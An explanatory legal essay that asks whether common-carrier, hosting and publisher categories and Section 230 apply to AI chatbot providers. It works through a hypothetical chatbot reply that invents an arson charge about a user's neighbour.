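# Do legal categories built for telecoms and platforms fit AI chatbots that write their own replies?

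## What do the carrier, intermediary and publisher categories assume, and how does a chatbot differ?

Communications law governs businesses that move, store or issue words. Lawmakers and judges built most of it around the telephone, the newspaper and, from the 1990s, the website, and sorted these businesses into rough classes. A common carrier, such as a phone company, must carry everyone's messages on equal terms and is normally not liable for their content. An intermediary, such as a web host, transmits, stores or finds content that other people supply. A publisher, such as a newspaper, issues statements to others and can be liable for them as if they were its own.

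AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit this scheme awkwardly. The company behind the chatbot takes in a user's message, or prompt, much as an intermediary would, but a computer model that the company has built or licensed writes the reply. Courts, regulators and legislators in Canada, the European Union and the United States therefore have to decide how to classify this company, the chatbot provider. In *When Intermediaries Become Participants*, Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, puts that decision ahead of the more familiar argument over who is liable for harm, and points out that classification also determines which agencies have jurisdiction and what compliance duties a company takes on.

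### A phone company, a web host and a newspaper

On a phone call, the callers supply every word. The phone company decides nothing about the content and ordinarily does not hear it. Under Canada's *Telecommunications Act* (1993), a carrier may not "control the content or influence the meaning or purpose" of what it carries for the public unless the regulator approves.

Common carriers must serve everyone equally and, in return, are not liable for what their customers say. *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (Volokh, 2021) gives the example of Verizon, which cannot cancel the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting number, even if the Klan advertises it so openly that Verizon could learn its purpose without listening to a call. Verizon is not liable for what the Klan says on the line. The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Common Carrier Status as Quid Pro Quo for § 230(c)(1) Immunity* cites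 a New York case for the rule that a phone company is not liable for libel even if it leaves a line connected after learning that the customer's answering machine plays a libellous message. In 1999 New York's highest court gave email services the same protection, comparing them to a phone company, which nobody expects or wants to police what its customers tell each other.

A web host is closer to its customers' words than a carrier is, because it stores the pages they write. It could open most of the files and can take any of them down, but nobody expects it to have read them all. American judges had already treated bookshops similarly. As The Volokh Conspiracy explains, a bookshop need not vet every book but can become liable if it learns of a specific libel and keeps selling the book. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, gives hosts a safe harbour on similar terms.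 A safe harbour is a rule that shields an intermediary from liability for other people's content, and a host keeps it only by acting quickly once it knows that particular material is illegal.

Congress gave online services broader protection in 1996. Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code) bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, whether or not anyone has complained. Copyright is an exception, and a host must still respond to the owner's notice, as Chaudhry notes in *AI and digital governance*.

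A newspaper's staff and outside contributors write the copy, its editors read it before it goes to print, and anyone who buys the paper can read it. The editors may reject anything. Volokh argues that readers buy the *Los Angeles Times* partly because they trust its editors to choose what to print, so a duty to carry everything would make the paper useless. In exchange for that freedom, the newspaper is fully liable for what it prints. Someone defamed in a reader's letter can sue the newspaper as well as the reader, although a court will more easily find a guilty state of mind when the paper's own employees wrote the words.

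As a rough principle, these bargains make a business responsible for words to the extent that it chose them or knew about them. Section 230 is an exception, since a website may choose among its users' posts and stay immune. The bargains also apply to activities more than to companies. Volokh notes that a phone company may include its own political views with the monthly bill without having to include anyone else's, and still be a common carrier for calls. The European Union's DSA likewise applies its rules service by service when a company offers several.

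The older rules also assume, mostly without stating it, that a person wrote the words. If the phone company is immune, the claimant can still sue the caller, and if a host is immune, the claimant can still sue its customer. It is unclear whom the claimant could sue when the only possible author is the intermediary's own software.

### One conversation about a neighbour

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a neighbour's full name and street and asks for information. The chatbot searches the web, finds a local newspaper's page about a quarrel over a fence, and accurately quotes a sentence from it. It then adds that police charged the neighbour with arson in 2019. There was no such charge, and the page doesn't mention one. The user, now furious, writes back with a plan to hurt the neighbour on Saturday.

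The prompt travels from the user's device over a telecom network to the provider's servers, where software has to read it to do anything with it. This differs from a phone call because the recipient is the company rather than another person.

The model receives much more than the user's prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from other programs. Assistant messages are the model's own output. Users typically see only their own messages and the model's replies, and may not know the others exist. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over the developer's, and the developer's take priority over the user's.

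Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, hidden instructions open every conversation in the Claude apps, and for current models the company publishes one version, which covers some chats with web search turned off. Someone who had asked Claude about the neighbour with web search on could not look up the instructions that shaped the answer. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages in its own products, including ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. A phone company would have no reason to make such a promise, because it has no comparable way to shape what callers hear.

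The next step, a web search, is optional but common. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of its queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the service typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search companies, and may add the user's general location. A search company could therefore receive the neighbour's name in a query that the user never typed. The service then adds the text of the newspaper page to the conversation as a tool message.

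The model then generates the reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given everything in the conversation so far, then selects one and adds it to the text. Engineers call this "sampling" from a model. The accurate sentence about the fence and the false sentence about arson both come from this procedure, which does not require a sentence to match a source. OpenAI lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among execution errors. Some models also write out hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and the user sees at most a summary of it.

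Providers commonly also run separate filtering software over prompts and replies, which can block a message or flag it for human review. A filter for violence might well catch the plan for Saturday but would probably miss the arson claim, which looks like any other sentence about a court case. Unless a filter flags a reply, no employee reads it before the user does.

OpenAI also keeps records of conversations. Ordinary chats stay in the user's account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep a copy of even a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat FAQ*.

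ChatGPT can also have a memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that the user has asked ChatGPT to remember from information that it draws from past chats. Either kind can affect a later answer, so the quarrel with the neighbour might affect a reply some weeks later. OpenAI warns on another help page that deleting a chat does not necessarily remove a memory that came from it. Unlike a web host, which stores a customer's files and returns them, ChatGPT can use a customer's stored words to write new text.

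Other companies may learn of the conversation too. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 chatbots and found that, together, they contacted domains belonging to 47 outside companies during normal chat sessions. Advertising was the largest category. Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. A connection to an advertiser's server does not prove that the advertiser received the text of the chat, but it does make these services less like a private phone line.

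### Which company, and whose words?

The "provider" discussed so far is often four businesses. A telecom network carries the traffic, a cloud host rents out the computers, a model developer trains the model and sets its basic rules, and a deploying company offers the model to the public under its own name. One firm can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT. OpenAI also sells access to its models to developers who build their own products, and gives the example of a customer service chatbot for an online shop.

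The bottom two layers are easy to classify. The network is a traditional carrier, and European Union lawmakers name cloud computing as an example of hosting. Neither layer had anything to do with the arson sentence. The upper two layers are harder. If the conversation about the neighbour took place on an estate agent's website, through an assistant that runs on a licensed model, the estate agent would be the chatbot provider, since it offers the service. It may have written some of the hidden instructions, but it did not train the model and may not know what system messages the developer has added above its own. The developer controls the model's training and its overriding rules, but the model cannot detect whether there is a separate end user. Neither company can see the whole page as an editor would. ChatGPT adds a further party through custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that outsiders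 set up with their own instructions.

A chatbot provider holds two sorts of text, the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply. For prompts, the provider looks like a host, because it receives and keeps content that someone else wrote. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT meets the EU's definition of a hosting service partly for this reason. The definition doesn't fit perfectly, because someone who asks about a neighbour wants an answer and probably isn't thinking about storage. Lorente and Gardhouse answer this objection for search engines. They argue that a modern service cannot work as users expect without keeping what they enter, so a user who submits a query implicitly asks for storage too.

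Sidney describes a chatbot's reply, by contrast, as "constructed, not merely transmitted," even where it draws on outside sources. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the chatbot service Character.AI, makes the same distinction by comparing chatbot platforms with fan-fiction sites. On a fan-fiction site, people write the stories and the platform hosts them, whereas the study holds a chatbot platform responsible for creating the risky content itself. The study found that Character.AI's users disagree about whom to blame for what a chatbot writes.

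Their disagreement is reasonable, since the user does contribute something. Chaudhry observes that a generative system and its user depend on each other, to an extent, to create content. How much each contributes varies widely. If a user pastes in a paragraph and asks for corrected spelling, nearly every word of the reply is the user's, while the answer to an open question is nearly all the model's. This is why *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) ties any analysis of immunity to the technical details of how a system works. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) also asks whose speech a model's output is.

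In the neighbour's case, the answer differs from one sentence to the next. The line about the fence came from the newspaper, and the plan for Saturday came from the user. The system produced the arson accusation itself, using a name and a street from the user and a quarrel from the newspaper. The provider is therefore not simply a host. It is not quite a newspaper either, because no one read the accusation before the system sent it, as an editor would have before printing it.

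One service can therefore fall into different categories for the user's messages and its own replies, much as a phone company is a carrier for calls and an ordinary speaker in its own mailings. The two are harder to separate in a chatbot because each reply becomes part of the conversation that the model works from, whereas a mailing never becomes part of the next phone call. Here, the user's threat is a reaction to a sentence that the provider's system made up.

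### Liability for content and duties toward the state

The neighbour might sue the provider over the arson claim. The police might ask the provider for the message about Saturday, along with the sender's name and address.

The neighbour's suit is about liability for content, meaning whether the provider must pay for harm caused by words and whether a legal protection blocks the suit. The police request involves separate duties that the provider owes to the state. These cover whether a company must be able to intercept conversations, what records it must keep, when it must hand them over, and whether it must report a danger without being asked.

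Liability for speech and the duty to assist police do not always go together. A phone company has almost no liability for what callers say, yet American carriers must build their equipment so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. The provision just before Section 230 in the U.S. Code lets carriers seek to recover the cost of that work through their charges. A newspaper is liable for everything it prints but has no duty to build anything for wiretaps.

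Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or the federal statute on the privacy of electronic communications. Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act* describes the European Union's DSA as providing both immunities and obligations. In the DSA, lawmakers called the safety duties "independent from the question of liability." Canada's Bill C-22 would require a broad class of "electronic service providers" to assist police and security services, and that label does not depend on who wrote the words.

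So a provider may get different answers to the two questions. A court could treat the provider as the author of the arson sentence, while the police treat it as the keeper of someone else's messages in the same log.

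## Can a chatbot be a common carrier?

If a chatbot provider were a common carrier, the neighbour would probably have no claim against it over the invented arson charge, and the provider would have to serve every customer on equal terms. Hardly anyone argues for both, but equal treatment alone has a good deal of political support, and some legal scholars want to require it of companies that sell access to AI models.

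### The American tests

In 1976, a federal appeals court in Washington settled on two marks of a common carrier while deciding disputes between state utility commissioners and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. A common carrier holds itself out to serve the public indifferently, meaning it doesn't decide case by case whom to deal with, and its customers send messages "of their own design and choosing."

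Chatbot providers come fairly close to holding themselves out in this sense. Almost anyone can open an account, and a carrier may set reasonable terms, so usage rules alone don't settle much. But providers also openly advertise a selective service, which matters more. In 2017 Judge Sri Srinivasan, defending the FCC's "net neutrality" rules against blocking or slowing websites, accepted that the rules would not bind an internet provider that told customers it was selling an edited internet. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* describes at length what its models will decline to do. One could object, with some force, that this reasoning excuses a company from a duty because it announced that it wouldn't perform it. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, doubts that common carriage is a coherent field of law.

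The requirement that the messages be the customers' own is harder for a chatbot to meet. Users write their prompts but not the replies, so the person who asked about the neighbour did not choose the sentence about arson.

In 1996, Congress wrote a more precise version of this idea into the Communications Act. The Act defines "telecommunications" as sending information that the user chose, between points that the user specified, "without change in the form or content." A company that sells this to the public offers a "telecommunications service" and is a common carrier to that extent. An "information service" offers "a capability for generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise using information over a telecom link, and its provider is not a carrier. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a ruling on net neutrality, the Sixth Circuit reduced the distinction to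 whether the service manipulates data.

Under these definitions, a chatbot is clearly an information service. The user does specify one point, the provider's servers, but the prompt goes no further on the user's behalf. When ChatGPT rewrites a question into search queries and sends them to outside companies, the user chooses neither the recipients nor the wording. The chatbot also generates its reply, and "generating" is the first verb on Congress's list. Congress took the distinction largely from the FCC, which in 1980 separated basic transmission from "enhanced" services, including those that give the customer "additional, different, or restructured information." That phrase describes ChatGPT well.

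Software that produces text can still be part of carriage. American phone companies must provide relay services for deaf callers, and since 2018 the FCC has let some of these services rely on speech recognition alone to caption the other party's words. A chatbot asked only to transcribe or translate what a person said would have a stronger case for being a common carrier than one asked an open question, although it would still be transforming information.

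Most of the litigation has been about a harder case, the internet connection itself. In *Brand X* (2005) the Supreme Court let the FCC treat cable internet as an information service. The majority thought it reasonable to ask what finished product the customer was buying, since a car dealer offers cars, not engines. Justice Scalia, dissenting, answered that a pizzeria that delivers is also offering delivery. The FCC later switched its position with each change of administration, classing broadband as telecommunications in 2015, as an information service in 2018 and as telecommunications again in 2024. Courts upheld the 2015 and 2018 decisions because they deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in June 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the definitions itself, held that broadband companies offer only an information service,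 and set aside the 2024 rules. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that *Brand X* did not dictate that result, because the judges read it as approving only one specific FCC decision.

A chatbot would not qualify as a common carrier under either side's reading. The FCC's theory in 2024 was that a broadband company carries data between consumers and "edge providers," meaning websites and online services, and ChatGPT is an edge provider. Scalia's analogy to a pizzeria that offers delivery doesn't make a chatbot a carrier either, because the user's own internet company delivers the chatbot's replies.

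The 2025 ruling matters to chatbots mainly because it limits who could change their legal status. The FCC can no longer reclassify a service and expect courts to defer, so Congress would probably have to act. States might also act, since their net neutrality laws remain in force after the ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. Congress also distinguished carriers from information services in CALEA, the 1994 statute on wiretap access, but defined carriers more broadly there.

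### Canada and the European Union

Two sections of Canada's *Telecommunications Act* impose the duties of common carriage. Section 27(2) forbids a carrier to discriminate unjustly or give anyone, including itself, an undue preference. Section 36 forbids it to control the content or influence the meaning of what it carries without approval from the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC).

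Both sections bind only companies that own or operate transmission facilities used to serve the public for payment. Parliament excluded apparatus whose functions are limited to tasks such as storing, modifying, retrieving or otherwise processing information, which fairly describes the computers that run a language model. A chatbot provider that has servers but no network is therefore very likely outside the definition.

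If section 36 applied to chatbots, providers would need the CRTC's approval for the ordinary running of their products, because hidden system messages influence the meaning of every reply, filters block some prompts, and the model refuses others. In 2016, after Quebec passed a law requiring internet companies to block unlicensed gambling sites, the CRTC said that carriers could not block websites without its approval, even if the province required it.

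Section 27(2) could still affect chatbots through the networks that carry them. In 2017 the CRTC ruled against the phone company Vidéotron, which had exempted certain music streaming services from its customers' data limits. A carrier that did the same for its own chatbot would presumably face the same objection. That would protect a chatbot from a network that favours another, but it would not govern what either chatbot says or to whom.

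The European Union has no single category called common carrier. A 2015 regulation puts the duty of equal treatment on companies that sell internet access. The *Electronic Communications Code* (2018) regulates a wider group that includes email and messaging apps, which it calls "interpersonal communications services." These services let a finite number of people exchange information directly and interactively, and the people who start or join the exchange decide who receives it.

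A chatbot is hard to fit into this category because a messaging service connects persons to each other, and a model is not a person, either human or corporate. A lawyer might still try to argue that it qualifies because the user is a person, the chat is interactive, and the Code's preamble allows communications with a company to count if a human being is on at least one side. But if the provider counts as the other party, it is corresponding with its own customer, as a shop does when it answers an email, and isn't carrying a message for anybody. The preamble also excludes websites and exchanges between machines, and the Code's wider definition excludes services that provide content or exercise editorial control over it.

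The one real exception is the group chat feature that OpenAI introduced in November 2025, which lets several people write to each other in ChatGPT while the chatbot takes part. The human messages look like interpersonal communications, unless regulators treat the feature as a minor addition to another service. Even if they do count, the provider would mostly acquire duties about security and confidentiality, and would not have to serve everyone who asks.

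### Calls for neutral platforms and neutral models

The legal definitions in all three places offer little support for treating chatbots as common carriers. Much of the enthusiasm for common carriage has come instead from the complaint that a few technology companies decide whose views people may see.

Justice Clarence Thomas turned that complaint into a legal argument in April 2021. In a separate opinion in a case about President Trump's Twitter account, he suggested that legislatures might treat large platforms as common carriers. He reasoned that they hold themselves out to the public, that a few of them control enormous networks, and that they "carry" information from one user to another. Texas and Florida passed laws along these lines the same year. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted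 the removal of political candidates. Reid recounts that legislators invoked common carriage to defend such laws against First Amendment challenges.

None of this applies easily to chatbots. Thomas's analogy depends on traffic between users, and the Texas law covers only services that let users communicate with each other. Someone chatting with Claude about tax policy has no audience that the provider could exclude them from.

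The newer demand is that the model itself be neutral. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." That December David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, wrote in a post that models should be "ideologically unbiased." Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* quotes and criticises the post. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported the request as an inquiry into political bias.

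This is close to the opposite of common carriage. A phone company is neutral because it stays out of the conversation. A chatbot asked whether a tax cut was wise has to write something in reply, and an official who wants that reply to be neutral has to decide what a neutral reply would be. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, say that the administration is pressing companies to match its own definition of acceptable viewpoints. The FTC's role is also odd, because its governing statute exempts common carriers, when they act as carriers, from its general power over unfair and deceptive conduct. If chatbots were carriers, the FTC would lose much of its authority over them.

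Requiring a chatbot to help both sides of a debate on the same terms looks more like carriage than requiring its replies to be neutral. Suppose a provider's model will draft a speech for one side of an abortion debate but not for the other. The reply helps deliver the user's own message, and a rule requiring equal help would not require anyone to decide what a neutral speech is. It would still oblige the company to have its software write things that the company would rather not write.

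### Editors, refusals and *Moody v. NetChoice*

That obligation conflicts with the reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about the Texas and Florida laws. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but the majority also gave guidance on social media feeds. It said that a company that selects, orders and labels other people's posts is making its own expressive product, much as a newspaper's editors do, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views. On that reasoning, Texas probably could not enforce its law against Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage.

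If choosing among other people's sentences is editorial, writing the sentences would seem to be more so. A feed could show posts in date order without anyone choosing among them. A chatbot has no such default, because the model has to select every word, and the company has shaped how it selects through training and written rules. Purnell argues similarly in *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (James Madison Institute, 2025) that providers, like newspapers, may generally decide what their models say and what they refuse. Purnell also wants providers to keep the legal protections of an intermediary in most cases, which would give them the advantages of both roles.

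However, *Moody*'s reasoning about feeds may not extend to chatbots. The majority said that it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it has an AI remove "hateful" posts and lets the AI decide what counts as hateful. Almost every chatbot reply raises the same doubt. OpenAI clearly made a choice when it wrote down how its models should treat political questions, but no one there chose to accuse the neighbour of arson. Whether a reply counts as the provider's protected speech is also disputed, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that it does. Thomas still thought after *Moody* that common-carrier doctrine should guide the lower courts.

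Refusals are a more practical obstacle. Providers train their models to refuse some legal requests, such as certain questions about pathogens or self-harm, because a small share of the people asking might use the answer to do damage. Common carrier rules would forbid this. Verizon cannot drop a lawful caller because it dislikes what the caller may be planning, and most people are comfortable with that because Verizon contributes nothing to the plan. A chatbot might contribute something useful to it, and it would be strange to hold a provider responsible for what its model writes while also forbidding it to refuse requests.

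### Equal access to the model underneath

Common carriage makes more sense when a software company buys access to a model and builds its own product on it. The buyer sends prompts through a developer interface, usually called an API, and the question is whether the model company may favour some buyers over others.

Public utility law, the broader tradition that includes common carriage, has always dealt with this sort of dependence. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, describes its test as a family resemblance rather than a strict checklist. Utilities tend to supply inputs to many other activities, provide services that customers can't trade among themselves, and operate where competition works badly. A model sold through an API has the first two features, but the third is more doubtful. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports one estimate that Anthropic had 40 percent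 of spending on API access, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. That market is concentrated, but OpenAI held half of it at the end of 2023, and a settled monopoly doesn't usually lose that much share. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a string of short-lived leaders can be as bad for dependent firms as one lasting monopolist, or worse, because even a brief advantage compounds quickly in this business.

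Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up that sold an AI coding tool whose default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Within a month Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models in five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors, and OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Anthropic also sells a coding tool, so it had a second reason to want Windsurf weaker, though the episode doesn't prove that this was its motive.

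A phone company could not cut off a customer because one of the phone company's rivals was about to buy that customer. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a comparable rule for model companies. Their sample bill, modelled on the ban on unreasonable discrimination in section 202 of the Communications Act, would prohibit unjust differences in price, speed, reliability or access between similarly situated customers, including the model company's own affiliates. A company could still sell better service at a higher price if it made the same offer to others. It could not charge customers for switching to another model or use their private business information to compete with them, and it would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

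The sample bill regulates how a company treats its customers relative to one another, not what the model says, so a company could keep its training and written rules if they were the same for everyone. This avoids most, though perhaps not all, of the trouble with *Moody* and with refusals. The exceptions cover sanctioned entities, legal orders, security, and fraudulent or illegal activity. They do not clearly cover a customer whose business is lawful but repellent, such as a company that wants to mass-produce racist pamphlets in a country that permits them. Whether the model company could turn that customer away would depend on what a court thought "unreasonable" meant, which is the Verizon problem again. The constitutional position is also unsettled because it is unclear whether a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment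 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) suggest equal-access rules further down the supply chain, for chips while they are scarce, for cloud computing, and for models and their APIs. Cloud computing is the easiest fit, because rented computing power is close to a commodity, like electricity, and the cloud provider has no part in writing the chatbot's replies. They concede that equal-treatment rules are hard to police, since regulators must examine particular business practices or wait for complaints from firms that may be afraid to report a supplier they cannot do without. For that reason they see some appeal in structural separation, which keeps a company out of a neighbouring business altogether, as Congress did in 1906 when it stopped railroads from hauling most goods in which they had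 a stake.

The conflict of interest has since grown because model companies have been buying applications. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point to OpenAI's purchases in coding, personal finance and health. They also discuss Cursor, a coding tool that let users choose among competing companies' models. By May, SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. Ramzanali and Wheeler warned that Cursor and the Grok business would then have an incentive to favour each other.

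None of these proposals relies on existing carrier law, because a model reached through an API still generates text and so, in American terms, is as much an information service as ChatGPT is. Equal access would need a new statute or possibly an FTC rule on unfair competition, though Ramzanali and Rajan expect such a rule would end up in court. In Europe the *Digital Markets Act*, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, already restricts companies from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI. No court in the three jurisdictions appears to have held that a chatbot provider is a common carrier, and the most developed legislative text on AI and carriage seems to be the sample bill in Ramzanali and Rajan's paper.

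## Does Section 230 protect replies that the provider's model writes?

Section 230 gives American online services much of a phone company's immunity without the duty to serve everyone. If it covers a chatbot's replies, the neighbour's claim over the invented arson charge would end almost immediately. Otherwise, the neighbour would still have to win under ordinary libel law, which is hard. No court appears to have decided this question in a case about a standalone chatbot, and the closest rulings concern software that writes advertisements.

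### The word "another"

Section 230's key clause bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. A company that runs an online service can also be an information content provider for some of the words on it, and the clause does not protect it for those words.

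Judges usually apply Section 230 as a three-part test. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* describes the test a Massachusetts court used in a case about whether Instagram's design harms children. Meta had to show that it was a provider or user of an interactive computer service, that the claim treated it as the publisher or speaker of the disputed information, and that the information came from another information content provider.

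A chatbot on a website or app easily meets the first part, because the term covers any service that lets many users reach a server. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, question whether a model that runs entirely on the user's own device would qualify, but they think a trivial connection to a server, such as a check of the time, would be enough. A libel claim meets the second part, since libel is about publishing a statement, but a claim about a dangerous product may not. In the neighbour's case, protection therefore depends almost entirely on whether someone other than the provider supplied the words.

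The provider probably can't rely on the argument that its chatbot is the separate "information content provider" the statute requires. Reason does describe ChatGPT as the information content provider and the speaker, but the statute's definition covers a "person or entity," and a company's own software is neither. A business that uses another company's model has a better argument. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley give the example of HuggingFace Chat, which offered only models that other developers had made. They think such a host is likely immune, while the model's creator may not be. The estate agent with a licensed assistant could try the same defence and point to the model's developer, but the defence would be weaker if the agent's own hidden instructions helped to produce the accusation.

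The leading case on what counts as "development" is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The website matched people looking for housemates. It made every user state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings people saw. Housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that a website helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had written the questions and required the answers, so it lost its immunity for them. It kept its immunity for an open comment box, even though some users had written discriminatory things there. Four years later the site won anyway, because the court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

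Two examples in the 2008 opinion suit chatbots well. A website stays immune if it corrects a user's spelling or trims a post for length, but it loses immunity if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal a piece of art, because the deletion created the libel. By this measure, whether the rewriting caused the harm matters more than how much was rewritten.

### The fence, from quotation to invention

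Suppose the newspaper had wrongly reported that the neighbour smashed the fence with a hammer, when a storm had blown it down. The chatbot could pass on that mistake in several ways or make a new one.

If the chatbot copies the newspaper's sentence word for word, its provider has added nothing, and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley expect Section 230 to protect the provider. The neighbour can still sue the newspaper.

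Courts have generally also protected snippets, which are quotations shortened by software. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched Google for his own name and found an excerpt from a list of Texas court cases. Google's software had joined the end of one entry, about indecency with a child, to the start of the next, his own lawsuit against Pringles. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because all the words came from someone else's page.

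Cutting text can even reverse its meaning. In 2021 a Google search about what to do when someone has a seizure returned, as the answer, text from a medical site's list of things *not* to do. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley suspect that a court would be less willing to protect this excerpt, because it reversed the meaning of the page and the reversal caused the danger. The excerpt is close to the deleted "not" in *Roommates.com*. But it also resembles O'Kroley's excerpt, which misled readers too, so the line is unclear. One difference is that O'Kroley's excerpt appeared in a list of search results and did not purport to answer a question.

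Section 230 is harder to apply when the chatbot paraphrases the newspaper. The chatbot might write that the neighbour "took a hammer to the fence after an argument." The wording is new but the accusation is the newspaper's, so under *Roommates.com* the provider has not contributed what makes it libellous. The statute gives this reading some support, because its definition of a protected service includes companies whose software can "digest" or "translate" content. A court that cared more about who composed the words could still decide against the provider. A paraphrase can also change the accusation, for example by saying that the neighbour took the hammer to family members. That accusation is new, and the newspaper is no longer its source.

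Now suppose the chatbot reads the newspaper page together with a court listing, which correctly records that a person with the same name in another town faced an arson charge in 2019. It then writes that the neighbour smashed a fence and was once charged with arson. The false statement exists only because the system joined the two sources. This is the most plausible place for the provider to become an information content provider, though older cases support both sides. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit treated Yelp's star rating as users' information, even though Yelp's software had calculated the average. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a judge's ruling that the data broker LiveRamp was itself the information content provider of the files it assembled for sale on individual people. A paragraph about a named neighbour looks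 much more like one of those files than like an average of star ratings.

The easiest case to classify is one where the model invented the claim, as in the original example. No page and no user had mentioned arson, so the provider cannot name anyone else as the source. Putting a link to the newspaper beside the false sentence doesn't change that, and Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn that it may make matters worse, because it lends the newspaper's authority to something the newspaper never printed. They cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 percent of the generated sentences. Newer systems presumably do better, but a provider cannot assume that a reply with footnotes contains only other people's information.

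Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe all this as a spectrum from a search engine to a "creative engine", and they expect most generative output to fall toward the creative end. In a particular lawsuit, it is more useful to ask whether the damaging part of the reply came from someone else. The provider could therefore be immune for the hammer but liable for the arson, just as Roommates.com was immune for its comment box but not for its questions.

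The user's words count as other people's information too. If the user had typed that the neighbour was an arsonist and asked for a polite letter to the council saying so, the model would be repeating the user's own accusation, and the provider would look much more like a host.

How the company trained the model may also matter. Paying people to write sample answers and rate the model's output makes a provider look more like a company producing speech for its own platform. Ratings that ordinary users volunteer are closer to third-party content. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley see a problem with this distinction. A company whose model learns mostly from user feedback has a better claim to immunity, but strangers can corrupt such a model, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A careful company that writes its own training material is more likely to lose immunity.

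### Scam advertisements and automated moderation

The first important ruling on AI tools came from a suit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose likeness scammers had used in Facebook advertisements for fake investments. Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising software adjusted the look of each advertisement to get more clicks, rather than only displaying what the scammers uploaded. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge thought that whether these adjustments were a material contribution was a question of fact.

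Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court examined the text of the advertisements more closely in two cases he decided on March 24, 2026. Both concerned scams that used Facebook advertisements to promote cheap Chinese shares so that the organisers could sell their own holdings at a profit. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the two cases.

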